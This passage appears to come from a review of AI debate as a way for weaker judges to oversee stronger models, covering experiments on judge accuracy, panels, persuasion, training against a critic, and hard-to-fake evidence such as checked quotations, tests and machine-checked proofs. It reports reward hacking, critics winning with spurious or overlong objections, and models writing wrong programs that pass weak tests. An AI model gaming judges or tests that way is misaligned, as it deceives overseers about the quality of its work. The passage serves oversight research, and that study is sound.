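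Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy is easy to beat because half of the consultants defend the wrong answer. Comparing debate with the judge's own unaided answer is a harder test. On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, debate beat the unaided answer for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. On text-only tasks where nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Verdicts on hidden-text tasks were slightly more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but there was no clear trend on other tasks.

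The transcripts suggest that one reason is that the judge could not follow valid objections. In 11 of 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro misjudged, it made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's case.

Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Judges accepted its answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on these judgments would reinforce the model's mistakes. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected more right ones.

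### Newer debaters and judges

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps if nothing is hidden from the judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic clearly helped in three of the five pairs of stronger and weaker models. With Claude Opus 4.6 arguing and Opus 4.5 judging, for example, the critic raised the judge's score by 15.7 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Scores for the other two pairs hardly changed.

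In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less once a critic had spoken. It treated the disagreement as testimony to summarise, which only replaced one authority with another. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues cannot separate the effects of the two conditions or rule out that more capable models simply do better. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement.

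People have benefited more consistently. Debates about COVID-19 claims raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 points in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), while consultancy did not raise it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and each judge chose an answer before and after reading the debate:

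| Judge | Right before the debate (%) | Right after the debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The comparison is less favourable to people than the title suggests, because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic, while most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly and had little room to improve. When prompts gave half of the model judges a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3 to 60.1 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 still did not improve. A belief given in a prompt is also an instruction, so a model that keeps it may just be following the prompt.

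People reached 57.6 percent accuracy here, compared with 88 percent in the debates about stories. The topics and judges were different, so the gap doesn't measure how much checked quotations help. But the debaters here had no hidden text to quote, and readers could easily have been comparing two equally fluent accounts.

Conferring with other judges can make verdicts worse. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel after each debate. Judges who alone held the right answer abandoned it in 25.8 percent of cases, while judges who alone held the wrong one corrected it in 17.7 percent. When panels did not have to agree, the judges defending the right answer had even reported slightly more confidence. Panels that mixed models showed the opposite pattern, though the contrast was statistically clear only with seven judges. Among human judges, taking a vote after the debate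 worked best, and further discussion did not improve the results.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that verdicts became less robust when model judges debated each other in a system called ChatEval. It suggests that judges with a dominant tone or more structured arguments persuade the others, sometimes by appealing to authority, and that arguments made early and repeated often anchor the discussion. The evidence for this is a set of selected cases, so tone is one of several possible explanations.

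*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) sets a neutral explanation of the right answer against a forceful, emotional defence of a wrong one, with the same word limit for both. Only the wrong side argues forcefully, so a judge's mistake could come from the tone or from the false claim itself. Swapping the tones, so that the right answer is defended forcefully and the wrong one neutrally, would show which one misled the judge.

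The premise that truth is easier to argue for is also in some doubt. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that, in conversations with language models, people who were unsure of an answer were as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth. Falsehoods did worse only with people who were already confident of the truth, who least need help. In the experiment that compared human and model persuaders, the humans had a significant advantage when arguing for the truth, but the models did not.

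Even where models argue better for true answers, this may be because they believe those answers, not because the answers are true. The true answer in those conversations was always the one the model would have given if asked neutrally. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models are more persuasive when they defend what they already believe. Two copies of one model usually share their mistakes, so if both are wrong about a question, the copy defending the right answer starts at a disadvantage.

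### Training against a critic

Nearly all of these debates left the models unchanged, so they could test steps 3 to 5 only indirectly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a weaker model's verdicts. The trained model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition-style mathematics problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions and did not change during training. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

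Without a critic, the results matched the risk argument. The judge's approval kept rising while its verdicts became less accurate, and the accuracy of the solutions peaked and then fell. In the other version, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent with rewards based on the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak itself. A developer who doesn't know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training, so a method that gets worse after its peak is risky to use.

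In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Capping critiques at 150 words solved this but also limited what the critic could explain. According to Kenton and colleagues, in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A critic can therefore protect the judge from the first model's cues while learning to exploit other cues itself.

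### Evidence that is harder to fake

Khan and colleagues also tested which part of a debate helped a GPT-4 Turbo judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could give only quotations, less accurate when they added their own arguments, and least accurate when they gave only arguments. Kenton and colleagues (2024) conclude that checking quotations contributed more to accuracy on these stories than arguing did. They doubt that people supervising very capable systems would have a tool for checking quotations.

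Anyone can fake a quotation if nobody checks it. Suppose a story contains a sentence that clearly supports the right answer for 80 percent of questions, and one that appears to support the wrong answer for 20 percent. If debaters can invent quotations, both sides will always have a perfect one, so having a supporting quotation carries a likelihood ratio of 1. If a program checks the quotations against the story, the ratio is 4. Training can make a debater better at finding such sentences but can't add new ones to the story, so step 4 soon reaches a limit.

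Wen and colleagues trained without this limit. One of their reward models had learned from people's judgements in the story debates, but no program checked the quotations when the reward model scored new arguments, so invented evidence could score as high as real evidence.

A cue helps a judge only if it is harder to produce for a wrong answer than for a right one. A 40-page report with charts takes a person weeks, but that effort alone doesn't make it a useful cue, because a false conclusion takes about as long to write up as a true one. The cue must also remain harder to produce for wrong answers after training, when the system has had thousands of attempts at finding an easy way to produce it.

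A working link meets the condition only weakly. Checking that the link opens rules out invented addresses, but a wrong answer can link to a real page as easily as a right one. Links to the preprints about bixonimania, the invented eye disease, would have worked until the server removed them. The check is more useful if it also confirms that the page supports the claim, and more useful still if neither the answering system nor its allies can write to the source.

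Tests that run a program are much better evidence than a comment calling it "correct code", since a broken program has to behave correctly to pass them. Their value depends on how much they cover and whether the system can predict them. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed two simple tests, and the trained model then wrote wrong programs that passed all three to five tests devised by an evaluator. One of these programs passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests for its problem. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, and its error was easy to see. A large, varied set of tests kept out of training would be harder for a wrong program to pass.

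Machine-checked proofs meet the condition best. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so unless the checker has a bug or someone adds a false assumption, no amount of training will produce an accepted proof of a false statement. The main weakness is that the question may be translated incorrectly into formal language. For example, a system might prove that an algorithm always returns a sorted list when the user also needed the list to contain the original items. An algorithm that always returned an empty list would satisfy that formal statement. The judge therefore still has to read the statement, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.

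Checking quotations helps only if the judge uses the results. Some model judges in the story debates accepted quotations marked as unverified, despite warnings in their instructions. Deleting those quotations before the judge sees them would be safer than labelling them.

A genuine quotation can still mislead by leaving out context. If a report says that a drug was safe in adults but harmed children, a debater can quote only the first half, and the quotation will still pass every check. An opponent can supply the rest, so checked quotations and debate work better together than either does alone. But the opponent has to find the missing passage. In the story debates that people misjudged, the most common cause was a weak case for the right answer, usually with badly chosen quotations. Some right answers also have no passage to quote. If the right answer is that a captain never learns who sabotaged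 the ship, no sentence in the story says so, but the debater defending the wrong answer may find a line in which the captain looks suspiciously at the engineer.
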